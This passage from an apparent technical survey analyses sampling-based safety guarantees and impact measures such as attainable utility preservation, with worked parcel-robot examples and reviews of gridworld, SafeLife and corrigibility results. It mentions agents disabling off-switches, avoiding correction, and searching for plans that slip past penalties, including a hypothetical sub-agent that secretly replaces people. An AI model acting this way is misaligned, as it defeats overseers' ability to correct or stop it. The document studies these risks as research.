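The bound depends on *d* because few of the sampled constraints affect the solution. Shang and You define a support constraint as one whose removal would change the optimal solution, and a convex problem with *d* variables has at most *d* of them. The solution is in effect fitted to those draws, and the others serve as a test that it passed. When *d* is 1, the sum reduces to (1 − ε)^*N*, the same as for a policy fixed beforehand. Campi and Garatti also show that the bound is exact for problems that always have *d* support constraints, so no tighter bound holds in general.

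Planning in a small, known environment fits this theorem. A policy's value is linear in its discounted visits to each state-action pair, and those visits satisfy linear equations. A limit on the expected total loss of attainable value is also linear, because the designers can compute in advance the loss that each action causes under a given *R*. Each state contributes one free variable for every action beyond its first. The parcel robot has three options at Start and no choice elsewhere, so *d* is 2.

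The table gives the largest violation probability that each sample leaves open at 95 percent confidence.

| Sampled functions | Policy fixed beforehand | Chosen with *d* = 2 | Chosen with *d* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% | no bound |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% | 47% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 5.2% |

For planning purposes there is a simpler formula. Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, state it as a sufficient sample size:

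$$N\;\ge\;\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac1\beta+d\right).$$

With *d* = 10, ε = 0.05 and β equal to one in a million, this gives 953 functions, although the sum in the theorem would already be small enough at about 640. Relaxing the confidence parameter β to one in twenty only lowers the number to 520, but reducing the violation probability ε from 5 percent to 1 percent multiplies the sample size by five.

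The required sample size grows only in proportion to *d*. An environment with a hundred states and two actions in each has *d* = 100 and needs 4,553 functions for the same ε and β. A list that bounds the attainable value of every function can grow exponentially. The sampled guarantee needs far fewer functions because it may fail for a small fraction of them, and it does not identify which ones.

### Neural networks and other non-convex choices

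The theorem doesn't cover a policy computed by a neural network, because the problem isn't convex in the network's weights. The number of support constraints could then exceed the number of variables, and a flexible enough policy could fit each sampled function separately.

The counting argument for finite lists still applies in principle, because a computer stores each weight with finitely many digits. But a network with a million 16-bit weights has so many possible settings that certifying ε = 5 percent this way would take more than 200 million sampled functions. Wu, Wagner and colleagues use the VC dimension, a finer measure of a class's flexibility. This method covers more general cases than the scenario approach but typically needs larger samples. Another option is to solve the problem first and then assess the risk from the solution. According to *Probabilistic feasibility guarantees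 for solution sets to uncertain variational inequalities* (2020), this has extended the scenario approach from convex programs to decision problems in general.

The simplest remedy is to draw a second sample. The designers train the policy however they like on one set of functions, then test the finished policy on a fresh set. Because the policy was fixed before the second draw, the formula (1 − ε)^*N* applies even if the policy is a neural network. This works only if they test once. If the policy fails and they retrain it until it passes the same test, they are again using the sample to choose the policy.

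### Estimating an average

Sometimes designers want the mean of some quantity over reward functions, such as the average loss of attainable value. Hoeffding's bound covers this case. If the quantity always lies between 0 and 1, the mean of *N* independent draws differs from the true mean by *t* or more with probability at most

$$2e^{-2Nt^2}.$$

At 95 percent confidence, the possible error is about 0.61 with five draws and 0.25 with thirty. The first figure is hardly informative for a quantity between 0 and 1. The error shrinks with the square root of *N*, so halving it takes four times as many draws, and an error of 0.01 takes 18,445. Certifying a violation probability of 1 percent took only 299 draws, because a sample with no violations limits the probability of a rare event more tightly than a sample of mixed scores limits an average.

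As with violations, the bound applies to a quantity the designers fixed before sampling. If they compare many policies on the same draws and keep the one with the best average, that average will tend to be better than the policy's true average over the whole distribution.

### The true reward is not one of the draws

The results so far apply to a new function drawn from *Q*, but designers care about the true reward, which no one drew from *Q*. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about sampled models of an environment. The scenario approach shows that violations are rare under the sampling distribution, but it doesn't certify safety for a fixed true model that didn't come from that distribution.

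In control engineering the gap is often small. Zieglmeier and colleagues build their scenarios from the controller's past prediction errors, and the next error plausibly comes from much the same source. In tests on a simulated Boeing 747, their method greatly reduces how often the controller breaks its limits. By contrast, designers of reward functions have no comparable process that keeps producing true reward functions for them to record.

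The distribution can also serve only to measure volume. In *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025) sample a system's states uniformly. They stress that this distribution is a reference measure chosen by the user, not the true distribution of states, so their guarantee is about the share of a region's volume. If we read a sample of reward functions in the same way, a violation probability of 1 percent means that the condition fails in 1 percent of the volume of reward space, and the true reward could still be in that 1 percent.

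To say more, designers need to express their uncertainty about the true reward as a probability distribution of its own, a prior. Let *p* be the density of this prior and *q* the density of *Q*, and suppose that *p* is never more than κ times *q*. If *F* is the set of functions that break the condition, then

$$\Pr\{R^{\text{true}}\in F\}=\int_F p\,dR\;\le\;\kappa\int_F q\,dR=\kappa\,V(\pi)\;\le\;\kappa\,\varepsilon .$$

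Each percentage point of violation probability under the sampling distribution may therefore mean κ percentage points for the true reward. If κ is 100 and the designers want at most a 1 percent probability that the true reward violates the condition, they need ε = 0.0001. For a policy fixed before sampling, this takes about 30,000 sampled functions at 95 percent confidence, compared with 299 for ε = 0.01.

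The factor κ can easily be much larger than 100. Suppose the designers draw each state's reward uniformly between 0 and 1, but believe that each true value lies in a particular half of that range and consider all combinations of values within those halves equally likely. Their prior is then twice as dense as *Q* in each dimension, so κ is 2 for one state, 16 for the parcel robot's four states and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred states. κ can therefore grow exponentially with the number of variables, while the sample size the theorem requires grows only in proportion to that number.

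If *Q* never produces functions like the true reward, κ is infinite and no sample is large enough. For example, if the program draws only functions that reward one fruit at a time, shutting the gate passes any number of tests, however much it hinders an agent whose true task is to fetch both.

Designers who could sample from their own prior would have κ = 1 and need no correction. They would have to express their beliefs about what they want in a form that a program can sample, which is easier than writing down the true reward but still difficult. The sample would also omit any consideration they failed to imagine, because their prior would omit it too.

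### How often, but not how badly

The violation probability counts failures regardless of their size. Suppose attainable value can range from 0 to 10. One action lowers attainable value by 0.01 for 5 percent of reward functions, and another lowers it by 9 for 1 percent of them. The second action has the lower violation probability, although its average loss is 0.09, compared with 0.0005 for the first.

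Averages take severity into account, but a small sample can't estimate this one accurately. With thirty draws, Hoeffding's bound allows an error of a quarter of the range, or 2.5 units of value. Thirty draws also have a 74 percent chance of missing all the badly affected functions, which would make the second action appear harmless.

Designers can make the condition account for severity by tolerating losses up to some amount *c*. The violation probability then counts only losses greater than *c*, though it still doesn't limit how much greater they are. Some tolerance is necessary anyway, because without it a single sampled function that gives Start the highest reward would keep the parcel robot there forever. With independent uniform rewards, a quarter of all functions give Start the highest reward. Five draws include at least one such function 76 percent of the time, and thirty almost always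 do, so a large sample with no tolerance immobilizes the robot just as the full class does.

### Policies certified on sampled environments

Researchers have applied these methods to sequential decisions, mostly by sampling environments or tasks. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) considers a drone that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles, in wind that varies from day to day. Each day's conditions define a different MDP, drawn from an unknown distribution.

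Their method trains a policy on one sample of environments, using any technique, and certifies it on a separate sample. The researchers don't know the transition probabilities even in the sampled environments, so for each environment in the second sample they estimate them from recorded runs and calculate a lower limit on the policy's performance that holds with high confidence. The guaranteed level is the lowest of these limits. Their first theorem bounds the risk that the policy performs below this level in a new environment from the same distribution, allowing for the chance that a few of the limits are wrong.

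For the drone, the researchers used 300 environments for training and 300 for certification. The policy's guaranteed probability of success was 0.71, and its lowest true probability in the sampled environments was 0.711. At 99 percent confidence, the theorem limited the risk of falling below 0.71 to 2.7 percent. If the researchers had known each environment exactly, the formula for a fixed policy would have given a bound of 1.5 percent. In 1,000 fresh environments, the policy fell below 0.71 in 0.3 percent of cases. Across all six test problems, the measured risk was between 0.2 and 0.5 percent, well within the bounds.

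A second theorem lets users raise the guaranteed level by ignoring a few of the worst environments. For the drone, discarding the worst ten raised the risk bound to 7.5 percent and the measured risk to 5.7 percent.

Schnitzer and colleagues note that their results apply directly when the reward function also varies between samples. The guarantee would then cover a new reward function from the same distribution, which suits a robot that will receive many tasks of a known kind better than one that has to respect a single true reward. The guarantee also concerns how well a fixed policy performs, so to certify that an action preserves attainable value, the designers would have to solve a new planning problem for each sampled function.

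### Constraints learned from many tasks

In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) sample tasks to find out what an agent should never do. For example, a kitchen robot shouldn't break plates, whether it is making toast or clearing the table. The learner is given expert demonstrations of several tasks and the reward function for each, but not the safety constraint that the tasks share. It infers the constraint from behaviour that would have earned more reward but that the experts avoided.

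With one task, the learner may forbid everything that the expert had no reason to do. More tasks show more of what is allowed. Lindner and colleagues also learn from people with different goals, but their agent can only mix behaviours that somebody has demonstrated. Kim and colleagues drop this restriction so that their agent can do new things, but they lose the firm safety guarantee that came with it.

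Their statistical result assumes that tasks are independent draws from one distribution. For a finite class of candidate constraints 𝓕 and tasks of *T* steps, they apply Hoeffding's bound to each candidate and add up the chances of error. To estimate every candidate's average score within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to see a number of tasks on the order of

$$\frac{(2T)^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta}.$$

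They then prove that an agent that plans under the learned constraint will be nearly as safe as the experts, and earn nearly as much reward, on average over new tasks. Because this guarantee covers only the average, an agent could break plates in one rare task and still satisfy the theorem.

In the main experiment, a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze and is penalized for walking through the walls. The learner received demonstrations of ten tasks with different starting points and goals. From a single task, it inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a constraint from each task separately and combining the ten didn't work either. When it learned one constraint from all ten tasks together, it approximately recovered the maze and matched the experts' reward and safety.

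The theorem doesn't explain this success, because ten draws estimate even a single average only to within 43% of its range. The maze's walls are the same in every task, so ten routes through it probably reveal most of them. The experiment also doesn't measure how safe the agent would be in a new task, because the learner had demonstrations of all ten tasks on which Kim and colleagues report results.

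### Making sure that one sample is close to the truth

Vignola and colleagues instead use a random sample to keep an agent's expected cost below a limit in every episode of training. The agent doesn't know the dynamics of its environment, so it draws *M* possible versions of them from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and chooses only policies that are safe under all of them.

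The truth doesn't have to be a draw from this distribution. It only has to belong to a known class of functions that don't stray too far from an initial estimate. The proof then shows that a large enough sample very probably contains at least one function that is within a distance ζ of the truth everywhere. If a single draw is that close with probability at least *p*, then all *M* draws miss with probability at most (1 − *p*)^*M*, so it is enough that

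$$M\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)},\qquad p=e^{-d_x\left(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta)\right)}.$$

Here *d*ₓ is the number of variables that describe the state, *B* limits how far the truth can be from the initial estimate, and φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. A policy that is safe under every sampled model is also safe under the one close to the truth. Vignola and colleagues tighten the cost limit enough to cover the difference between that model and the truth. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the agent is safe in every episode. Under further assumptions, the agent also stops exploring after finitely many episodes, and its final policy is close to the best it could safely reach.

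The same idea applies to reward functions. Suppose a program draws the parcel robot's four rewards uniformly between 0 and 1, and no true value lies within 0.05 of either end. Each draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being within 0.05 of the true reward in all four states. We need about 30,000 functions to get at least one such draw with 95 percent confidence, three times as many as in an evenly spaced grid. If an action doesn't lower the attainable value of any of these functions, then with γ = 0.9 it lowers that of the true reward by at most 1. This resolves both earlier difficulties, because it covers a true reward that nobody drew from *Q* and limits the size of the loss. But the number of functions needed again grows exponentially with the number of states.

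The dynamics have the same problem, because *p* shrinks exponentially with *d*ₓ. Vignola and colleagues call their bound conservative and don't use it to set *M* in practice. They chose thirty samples for their Gaussian-process experiments to match the amount of computation an earlier method used. In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the agent kept within its cost limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. An agent that enforced the limit only for the average model broke it in both tasks. These main experiments drew each transition separately, a shortcut that the theorems don't cover. In a direct comparison, the version that follows the theory also had no violations.

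For larger problems, the researchers replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of just five neural networks. They describe this version as a heuristic, since nothing ensures that any of the five is close to the truth. They tested it on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres to reach a goal. The car first trained on 25,000 recorded steps of safe driving, then learned for 75 more episodes. In three runs, it improved on its original policy while keeping its average collision cost within the limit. A version that used only the average of the networks' cost estimates had higher costs during training.

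So five samples can be enough in practice, as five auxiliary rewards were in gridworld tests of an impact measure, even though five passes rule out only violation probabilities above 45 percent at 95 percent confidence. Five are probably enough because the harms in these tests register in a large share of the samples. If half of all functions register a harm, five draws miss it only 3 percent of the time. All five networks had also learned the race car's dynamics well from its recorded driving before they were used to keep it safe.

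## Impact measures: from every computable utility function to one random reward

Five random reward functions were enough in gridworld tests of attainable utility preservation (AUP), an impact measure that Turner proposed in 2018. The original version penalized an agent for changing its attainable value under any computable utility function. Later versions reduced this infinite class to thirty functions and then to one.

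### A penalty over every computable utility function

In the 2018 proposal, a utility function gives a number between 0 and 1 to each history of actions and observations. Let *Q*ᵤ(*a*) be the most that the agent can expect under utility function *u* if it takes action *a* now and then acts optimally for *u* over a fixed number of steps. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. In simplified form, the penalty is

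$$\text{Penalty}(a)=\sum_{u} w_u\,\bigl|Q_u(a)-Q_u(\varnothing)\bigr|,$$

where the sum runs over all computable utility functions and the weights *w*ᵤ add up to at most 1. (The full version also compares attainable values after a long stretch of inaction, to catch delayed effects.) Because of the absolute value, the agent pays for gaining abilities as well as for losing them.

To set the scale, the designers pick a small reference action, such as making one paperclip, and give the agent a budget of a few times that action's penalty. They then divide every penalty by the budget. The agent's own utility never exceeds 1, so an action whose penalty exceeds the budget is never worth taking.

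Suppose an agent can stand in one of three squares, and the class contains one utility function for each square. The agent is 95 percent sure that a person is about to switch it off, after which it would score 0 under all three functions. Disabling the switch raises each attainable value by 0.95, so the penalty is 0.95. Dividing by a budget of 0.5 gives 1.9, and the agent does not disable the switch. Three functions are enough here because shutdown affects nearly every function in the same way.

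### A witness for every action

Turner's first theorem was meant to show that if an action changes attainable value for the agent's own utility function, it also changes attainable value for some other utility function. In the original proof, the action raises the probability of some outcome that the agent's function rates highly, so attainable value must also rise for any other function that rates that outcome highly.

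A reader objected that this doesn't follow, because the action may also raise the probability of outcomes that score badly under the other function. The same reader offered a simpler proof, using the function that gives 1 to every history in which the agent takes action *a* at this point and 0 to every history in which it does nothing. Its attainable value is 1 after *a* and 0 after inaction, so the theorem is true and doesn't need the premise about the agent's own utility.

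The simpler proof also makes the theorem much less reassuring. A function of this kind exists for every action, whether it is raising an arm or breaking a vase. Turner expected the scaling to roughly cancel the effect of such functions, since the reference action has one too. If they do cancel, the penalty has to separate harmful actions from harmless ones through other functions, which the theorem does not provide.

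The theorem also gives no minimum penalty. If the only function affected by an action has a weight of one in a billion, the penalty is at most one in a billion. And knowing that an infinite class contains such a function gives no reason to expect one on a finite list.

### Four utilities and a bucket of paint

One of Turner's examples illustrates the second problem. An agent can knock over a bucket, which paints the floor, or enter a closet through a one-way door. There are four utility functions: "paint" gives 1 if there is paint on the floor, "no paint" gives 1 if there isn't, "closet" gives 1 if the agent is in the closet, and "no closet" gives 1 if it isn't. The agent's goal is "paint".

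Painting lowers the attainable value for "no paint" from 1 to 0 and leaves the other three unchanged, so the average change is 1/4. For entering the closet, the average change is 1/2, because the agent can then no longer reach the paint or get out. With a budget of 0.5, painting has a net utility of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent paints.

If the designers keep only two of the four functions, the penalties depend on which two.

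| Functions kept | Penalty for painting | Penalty for entering the closet |
|---|---|---|
| paint, no paint | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| paint, closet | 0 | 1/2 |
| paint, no closet | 0 | 1 |
| no paint, closet | 1/2 | 0 |
| no paint, no closet | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| closet, no closet | 0 | 1/2 |

Three of the six pairs don't register the paint, one doesn't register the closet, and two register both. All six are the same size and come from the same class. The first theorem doesn't help, even in its original form, because painting doesn't change the attainable value of the agent's own goal, since an agent that does nothing now can still paint later.

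Turner conceded at once that "in any real application, we can't consider all computable utilities". For near-term agents, Turner proposed supplying utilities related to the agent's surroundings, and conjectured that a factory robot with utilities for cleaning and stacking pallets would move around fairly carefully. For advanced agents, a random set might be enough, because power is useful for almost any goal. Turner later suggested penalizing an agent for becoming better able to pursue its own goal, which requires no list of other utilities. That would discourage a takeover, but it would do little to stop the agent from breaking a vase, because doing so hardly changes its power.

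### The finite version in the parcel room

Turner restates the method in the dissertation for Markov decision processes. The designers supply a finite auxiliary set, which need not contain the true reward, and the agent maximizes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the attainable value of the *i*th auxiliary reward if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and λ is the weight on the penalty.

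Suppose the parcel robot has two auxiliary rewards, one that gives 1 in Intact and one that gives 1 in Broken, with γ = 0.9. Suppose also that the room is slightly different, so that the robot can still go back and knock over the vase after delivering the parcel safely.

| Auxiliary reward | Wait | Corridor | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in Intact | 7.29 | 8.1 | 0 |
| 1 in Broken | 8.1 | 7.29 | 9 |
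| Total change from waiting | 0 | 1.62 | 8.19 |

After division by 15.39, the sum of the values for waiting, the penalty is 0.105λ for the corridor and 0.532λ for the shortcut, about five times as much. The shortcut still scores 0.9 higher on the designers' reward function, so the robot takes the corridor only if λ is above about 2.1. If λ is above about 77, even the corridor's penalty exceeds the value of the delivery, and the robot waits at Start forever. Neither auxiliary reward favours whole vases overall. The penalties differ because the robot can break a whole vase but can't mend a broken one.

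In the original room, the robot can't leave Intact, so taking the corridor lowers the attainable value of the second reward from 8.1 to 0. The total change is 8.91, compared with 8.19 for the shortcut, so the penalty now favours breaking the vase, even with the same two functions. How well a list of reward functions protects the vase therefore depends on whether breaking the vase closes off more options than a safe delivery does.

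### Thirty random rewards in five small rooms

Turner tested the 2018 version in small gridworlds, with utility functions that each picked out one state. Later experiments used random rewards in five gridworlds, each with a different possible side effect: the agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back, or block a pallet on its way to a person. In each trial, the program drew 30 auxiliary rewards by giving every state a random number between 0 and 1, and learned their attainable values over 6,000 episodes. The agent scored 1 for completing its task and −2 for the side effect, but never observed the −2.

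An AUP agent that planned nine steps ahead got the best outcome in all five rooms. An ordinary reinforcement learner failed three of them. A simpler AUP agent interfered with the off-switch because it compared actions only one step ahead, and the shutdown came too late for that comparison to capture its full effect.

Turner also varied the number of auxiliary rewards, averaging performance over 50 trials, and reported that "merely five sufficed". Turner argued that if protection required a list containing something like the true reward, a program would have to draw an enormous number of functions. The explanation had to be that attainable values under different rewards tend to move together.

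The content of the random functions seems to have mattered little in these rooms. Reaching the goal ended the episode and set every auxiliary value to 0, so the penalty for finishing was exactly λ. An agent with λ above 1 never finished, whichever thirty functions the program had drawn.

Relative reachability, an earlier measure by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach, which amounts to using a list with one function per state. The tested version failed the off-switch and conveyor-belt rooms. Turner traced both failures to other design choices: it penalized only decreases in reachability, and it compared the agent's situation with one in which the agent had never acted. Turner expected relative reachability to pass all five rooms with AUP's design choices, so random functions did no better than a systematic list would have. They needed less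 computation, though, because relative reachability has to compare all pairs of states, while AUP only has to learn a few value functions.

### One learned reward in SafeLife

SafeLife is a much larger test, with billions of states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many live neighbours they have, and adds an agent that builds or removes patterns. Green patterns lie around the agent's route, but its reward function ignores them. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end of a run differ from what they would have been without the agent.

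A reward function that gave each state its own random number would be far too hard to learn here. Turner instead let an agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, on the images the agent saw. The autoencoder compressed each image to one number, which Turner used as the single auxiliary reward. A control condition replaced the autoencoder with a random projection, a weighted sum of the shrunken image's pixels with random weights. The baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with no penalty.

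| Task | Side effects with the autoencoder reward, as a share of PPO's | Random projection |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, simple levels | 27.8% | slight reduction |
| Build patterns among cells that appear at random | 39% | 52% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | slightly worse than the autoencoder |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | no reduction |

The AUP agent achieved these reductions with little loss of reward. It earned 111 percent of PPO's reward on the task with randomly appearing cells, though it earned less than PPO on the task with more green cells. An agent with a cruder penalty, on any difference from the starting state, caused fewer side effects on the last two tasks in the table. But it usually earned no reward when cells appeared at random, because it was penalized for changes it hadn't caused.

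Turner tried 2, 4 and 8 auxiliary rewards on the simple building task and was surprised that 4 and 8 did poorly, since using more rewards had reduced side effects in the gridworlds. If the penalty worked by covering the space of possible rewards, more rewards should have covered more of it. Turner also suspected that the penalty was speeding up learning of the main task, in which case part of the benefit didn't come from preserving options.

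The one reward was also not drawn at random from all reward functions. An autoencoder learns whatever best summarizes the images, and live cells make up much of those images. The reward therefore probably had a better chance of registering damage to green patterns than a typical function on billions of states. The weaker results of the random projection fit this explanation. The sampling bounds in the previous section aren't useful for a list of one reward.

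### When attainable values move together

Turner's hypothesis is that destroying a pattern lowers attainable value for a wide range of reward functions, so that almost any one of them will register the loss. We can write the change that an action causes under reward function *i* as

$$\Delta_i = c + e_i,$$

where *c* is the average change over all functions and *e*ᵢ is the part peculiar to function *i*. A few random functions estimate *c* well if the peculiar parts are small. However many functions the designers draw, though, they learn nothing about *e* for the true reward.

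In the original parcel room, the peculiar part is everything. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the mean attainable value is 5 in both the Corridor and Broken. If the robot can still break the vase after delivery, the mean is 6.35 in the Corridor and 5 in Broken, so the harm lowers the average.

Krakovna raised the main objection to random functions in a discussion of impact measures. In the real world, most of the variation in a random utility function would come from things that nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules. Every action also has large effects that are hard to predict. For example, taking a different route to work may change which people are born. A measure that includes all of this can't distinguish a small action from a disastrous one, so the agent either does nothing or acts without restriction.

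Turner replied that the real-world version of the proposal grades what the agent observes, so arrangements of molecules that look the same are treated the same. Krakovna had anticipated this but pointed out that some things people care about are also hard to perceive, such as poisonous gas in a room. Limiting the agent's perception so that it can't distinguish the arrangements of molecules could also keep it from detecting the gas.

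Turner's other answer was that large changes in an agent's power affect even absurd utility functions. This seems right for takeovers and off-switches. It applies less well to poisonous gas, which a robot might release without gaining or losing power.

Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier proposed his own low-impact measure, objected that AUP depends crucially on a good set of utilities. Suppose an agent could turn off its observations for an hour and, during that hour, release a sub-agent that kills everyone and replaces them with robots that behave as the people would have. The values of utility functions that depend only on the agent's later observations, or only on the behaviour of those around it, might hardly change.

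Turner had argued that building a high-impact successor is about as impactful as being one, because the penalty doesn't depend on who does the damage. But a capable agent has a reason to look for plans that leave every listed value unchanged, and correlation measured on ordinary actions may not hold for plans chosen this way. To guard against such plans, Turner also proposed penalizing any step that doesn't make the agent's own goal more attainable than doing nothing would.

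Krakovna pointed to a method that learns what an agent should leave alone just by examining the starting state. Krakovna thought designers might also succeed by choosing utilities that reward a broad sample of what people care about, which seemed likely to be easier than learning human values in full. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, are less hopeful, because designers can misspecify these functions just as they can misspecify the main reward. In one of their examples, an AI system running a chemical plant is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little waste, most of it toxic, over one that produces more waste that is harmless.

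### Keeping the way back open

One result in this line of work does hold for every reward function: the limit on what an agent can lose while it can still return to its starting state. Turner proves a two-sided version, which also limits what the agent can gain. If the agent can certainly get from *s* to *s′* in *k*₁ steps and back in *k*₂, then for every reward function with values between 0 and 1,

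$$\bigl|V_R^{*}(s)-V_R^{*}(s')\bigr|\;\le\;\frac{1-\gamma^{\max(k_1,k_2)}}{1-\gamma}.$$

This also limits the AUP penalty for easily reversible actions, whatever list the designers choose. With γ = 0.97, the value used in SafeLife, a move that the agent can make or undo in five steps changes attainable value by at most 4.7, out of a possible 33.3.

So a single auxiliary task, "get back to where you were", can protect every reward function at once, but it penalizes the parcel robot's delivery as much as breaking the vase. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that must break eggs to make an omelette. A reward for reversibility is then the same whether the agent breaks an egg or sets the kitchen on fire.

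Their alternative assumes that a second, unknown task will follow the current one and start from whatever state the agent has left behind. Each possible future task is to reach one goal state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. If reaching goal *i* takes *N*ᵢ(*s*) steps from state *s*, the agent receives an extra reward proportional to

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_i \mathbb E\bigl[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\bigr].$$

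In the parcel room where the robot can still break the vase after delivery, this average is 0.475 in Intact and 0.25 in Broken. A reversibility reward is the special case where the starting state is the only goal. The full average includes that goal with a weight of one over the number of states. In a room with a thousand states, permanently losing the ability to return to the start therefore lowers that goal's contribution to the average by at most 0.001, so the bound for every reward function guarantees little.

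Krakovna and colleagues expect simple goals to cover more complicated tasks, since an agent that keeps two vases intact can also do a task that needs both. This reasoning works for vases but not for the agent that shut the gate, which could still get the apple or the banana but not both. Holding both fruits therefore has to be a separate goal, which a list of every state includes but a short sample may miss.

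Rewarding future options also gives the agent a reason to interfere. If a person is eating, future tasks that involve the food will soon be impossible, so the agent may take the food away. The remedy is to compare the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing since the beginning, and to reward the agent for a future task only to the extent that both could complete it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in deterministic environments this removes the incentive to interfere. The method also has the same incentives as relative reachability in these environments, and it avoided both side effects and interference in their gridworlds.

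They also describe a harm that a longer list wouldn't prevent. An agent goes out shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. AUP compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. It penalizes the agent for the vase when the agent opens the door. Once the agent is outside, though, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so AUP gives it no credit for closing the door. Comparing with inaction from the beginning would fix this, but in the conveyor-belt room it led agents to put the rescued vase back on the belt. In their review of these methods, Lindner and colleagues treat the choice of comparison as unsolved.

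### What the average is good for

Turner later found a setting in which preserving average attainable value is exactly the right thing to do. A person knows the true reward, the agent knows only a probability distribution 𝒟 over reward functions, and at each step there is a probability *p* that the person tells the agent which one is true. Until then, the agent should act as if its reward were

$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}[R(s)]+p\,\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}[V_R^{*}(s)],$$

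with a discount factor of (1 − *p*)γ. The first term is the average reward for the current state, and the second is the average attainable value from there. The future-task method is roughly the case in which 𝒟 treats all goal states as equally likely.

In the original parcel room, suppose the true reward is equally likely to give 1 only in Intact or only in Broken. The average attainable value is 8.55 at Start and 5 in either delivered state, and the average immediate reward is 0 and 0.5 respectively. Waiting is then worth 8.55*p* per step, compared with 0.5 + 4.5*p* after a delivery. The robot should wait if *p* is above about 12 percent and take the shortcut otherwise.

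The result is about the average over 𝒟, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will preserve attainable value for the reward that turns out to be true. An agent that expects a long delay will knowingly give up some possibilities. Unlike AUP, the objective rewards the agent for gaining options. Turner warns that this may be unwise if the agent shares its environment with people, because an agent rewarded for keeping many options may avoid correction.

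### Other people's options

All of these methods protect what the agent itself could still do. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) uses a Minecraft-like world in which several agents share tools. An agent that keeps a tool after finishing its job loses no abilities of its own, but the others can't work. The paper's agent therefore receives a finite set of value functions for others, with a probability for each, and earns a reward for leaving the world in a state where those values are high. One version uses the average value and another uses the lowest. The designers again have to supply a list, though describing what their colleagues do may be easier than describing everything that matters.

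*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises the same objection to AUP and to future tasks, and bases its own method on constraints against harming a recipient. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) stays closer to AUP. Its agent imagines several value functions and is penalized only for the average of the negative changes in them. In Turner's gridworlds, a version of AUP that penalized only decreases failed to stop the agent from disabling its off-switch, because avoiding shutdown raises attainable values.

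The finite version of AUP has no guarantee of its own about how often it fails. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists this among the method's limitations, along with the amount of computation the auxiliary values require and the lack of a principled way to choose λ. In practice, designers start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range of λ can be so narrow that a single reduction takes the agent from inaction to causing damage.

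### A corrigibility theorem with a list inside it

Nayebi uses AUP as one part of a larger guarantee. In the basic model, an assistant plays a single round and can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to approve it. It maximizes a weighted sum of five utilities, in descending order of weight: waiting for approval, keeping the off-switch working, saying only true things, having a low impact, and doing the task. The gaps between the weights are large enough that task performance never justifies violating any of the other four.

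The impact term uses *k* auxiliary utilities *u*₁, …, *u*ₖ, each of which gives a number between 0 and 1 to every state. If *b* is the assistant's belief about the state before its move and *b′* its belief afterwards, then

$$U_4=-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl|\mathbb E_{b}[u_i]-\mathbb E_{b'}[u_i]\bigr|.$$

Despite its name, belief-AUP compares the utilities of states, not attainable values. It measures options only if the designers choose utilities that measure them, such as one that equals 1 when the off-switch still works.

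Nayebi proves that every optimal assistant waits, tells the truth and keeps *U*₄ at exactly 0, and describes the last of these as caution or reversibility. The proof takes an assistant that sometimes has an impact and changes its message to a truthful one with none, assuming that such a message exists. If the original impact was |*c*|, the change gains at least |*c*|α₄ and loses at most 2*B*α₅, where *B* is the largest possible size of the task utility and α₄ and α₅ are the weights on impact and the task. It is therefore enough that

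$$\alpha_4>\frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5.$$

Nayebi calls *c*_min the smallest negative value that *U*₄ can take, but the argument covers every possible impact only if *c*_min is the negative value closest to zero. The proof assumes that *U*₄ takes finitely many values so that such a value exists.

The theorem requires nothing else of the auxiliary utilities. Nayebi remarks that their "diversity" from the other utilities will suffice for reversibility, but the paper doesn't define diversity and the proof never uses it. This is an outer "for all" in the earlier terms, so the theorem holds for whichever list of auxiliary utilities the designers choose, and that list determines what "reversible" means. Suppose the parcel robot's auxiliary utilities record only whether the off-switch works and whether the robot has power. Breaking the vase changes neither, so *U*₄ stays at 0 and the robot satisfies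 the reversibility clause even though it has broken the vase.

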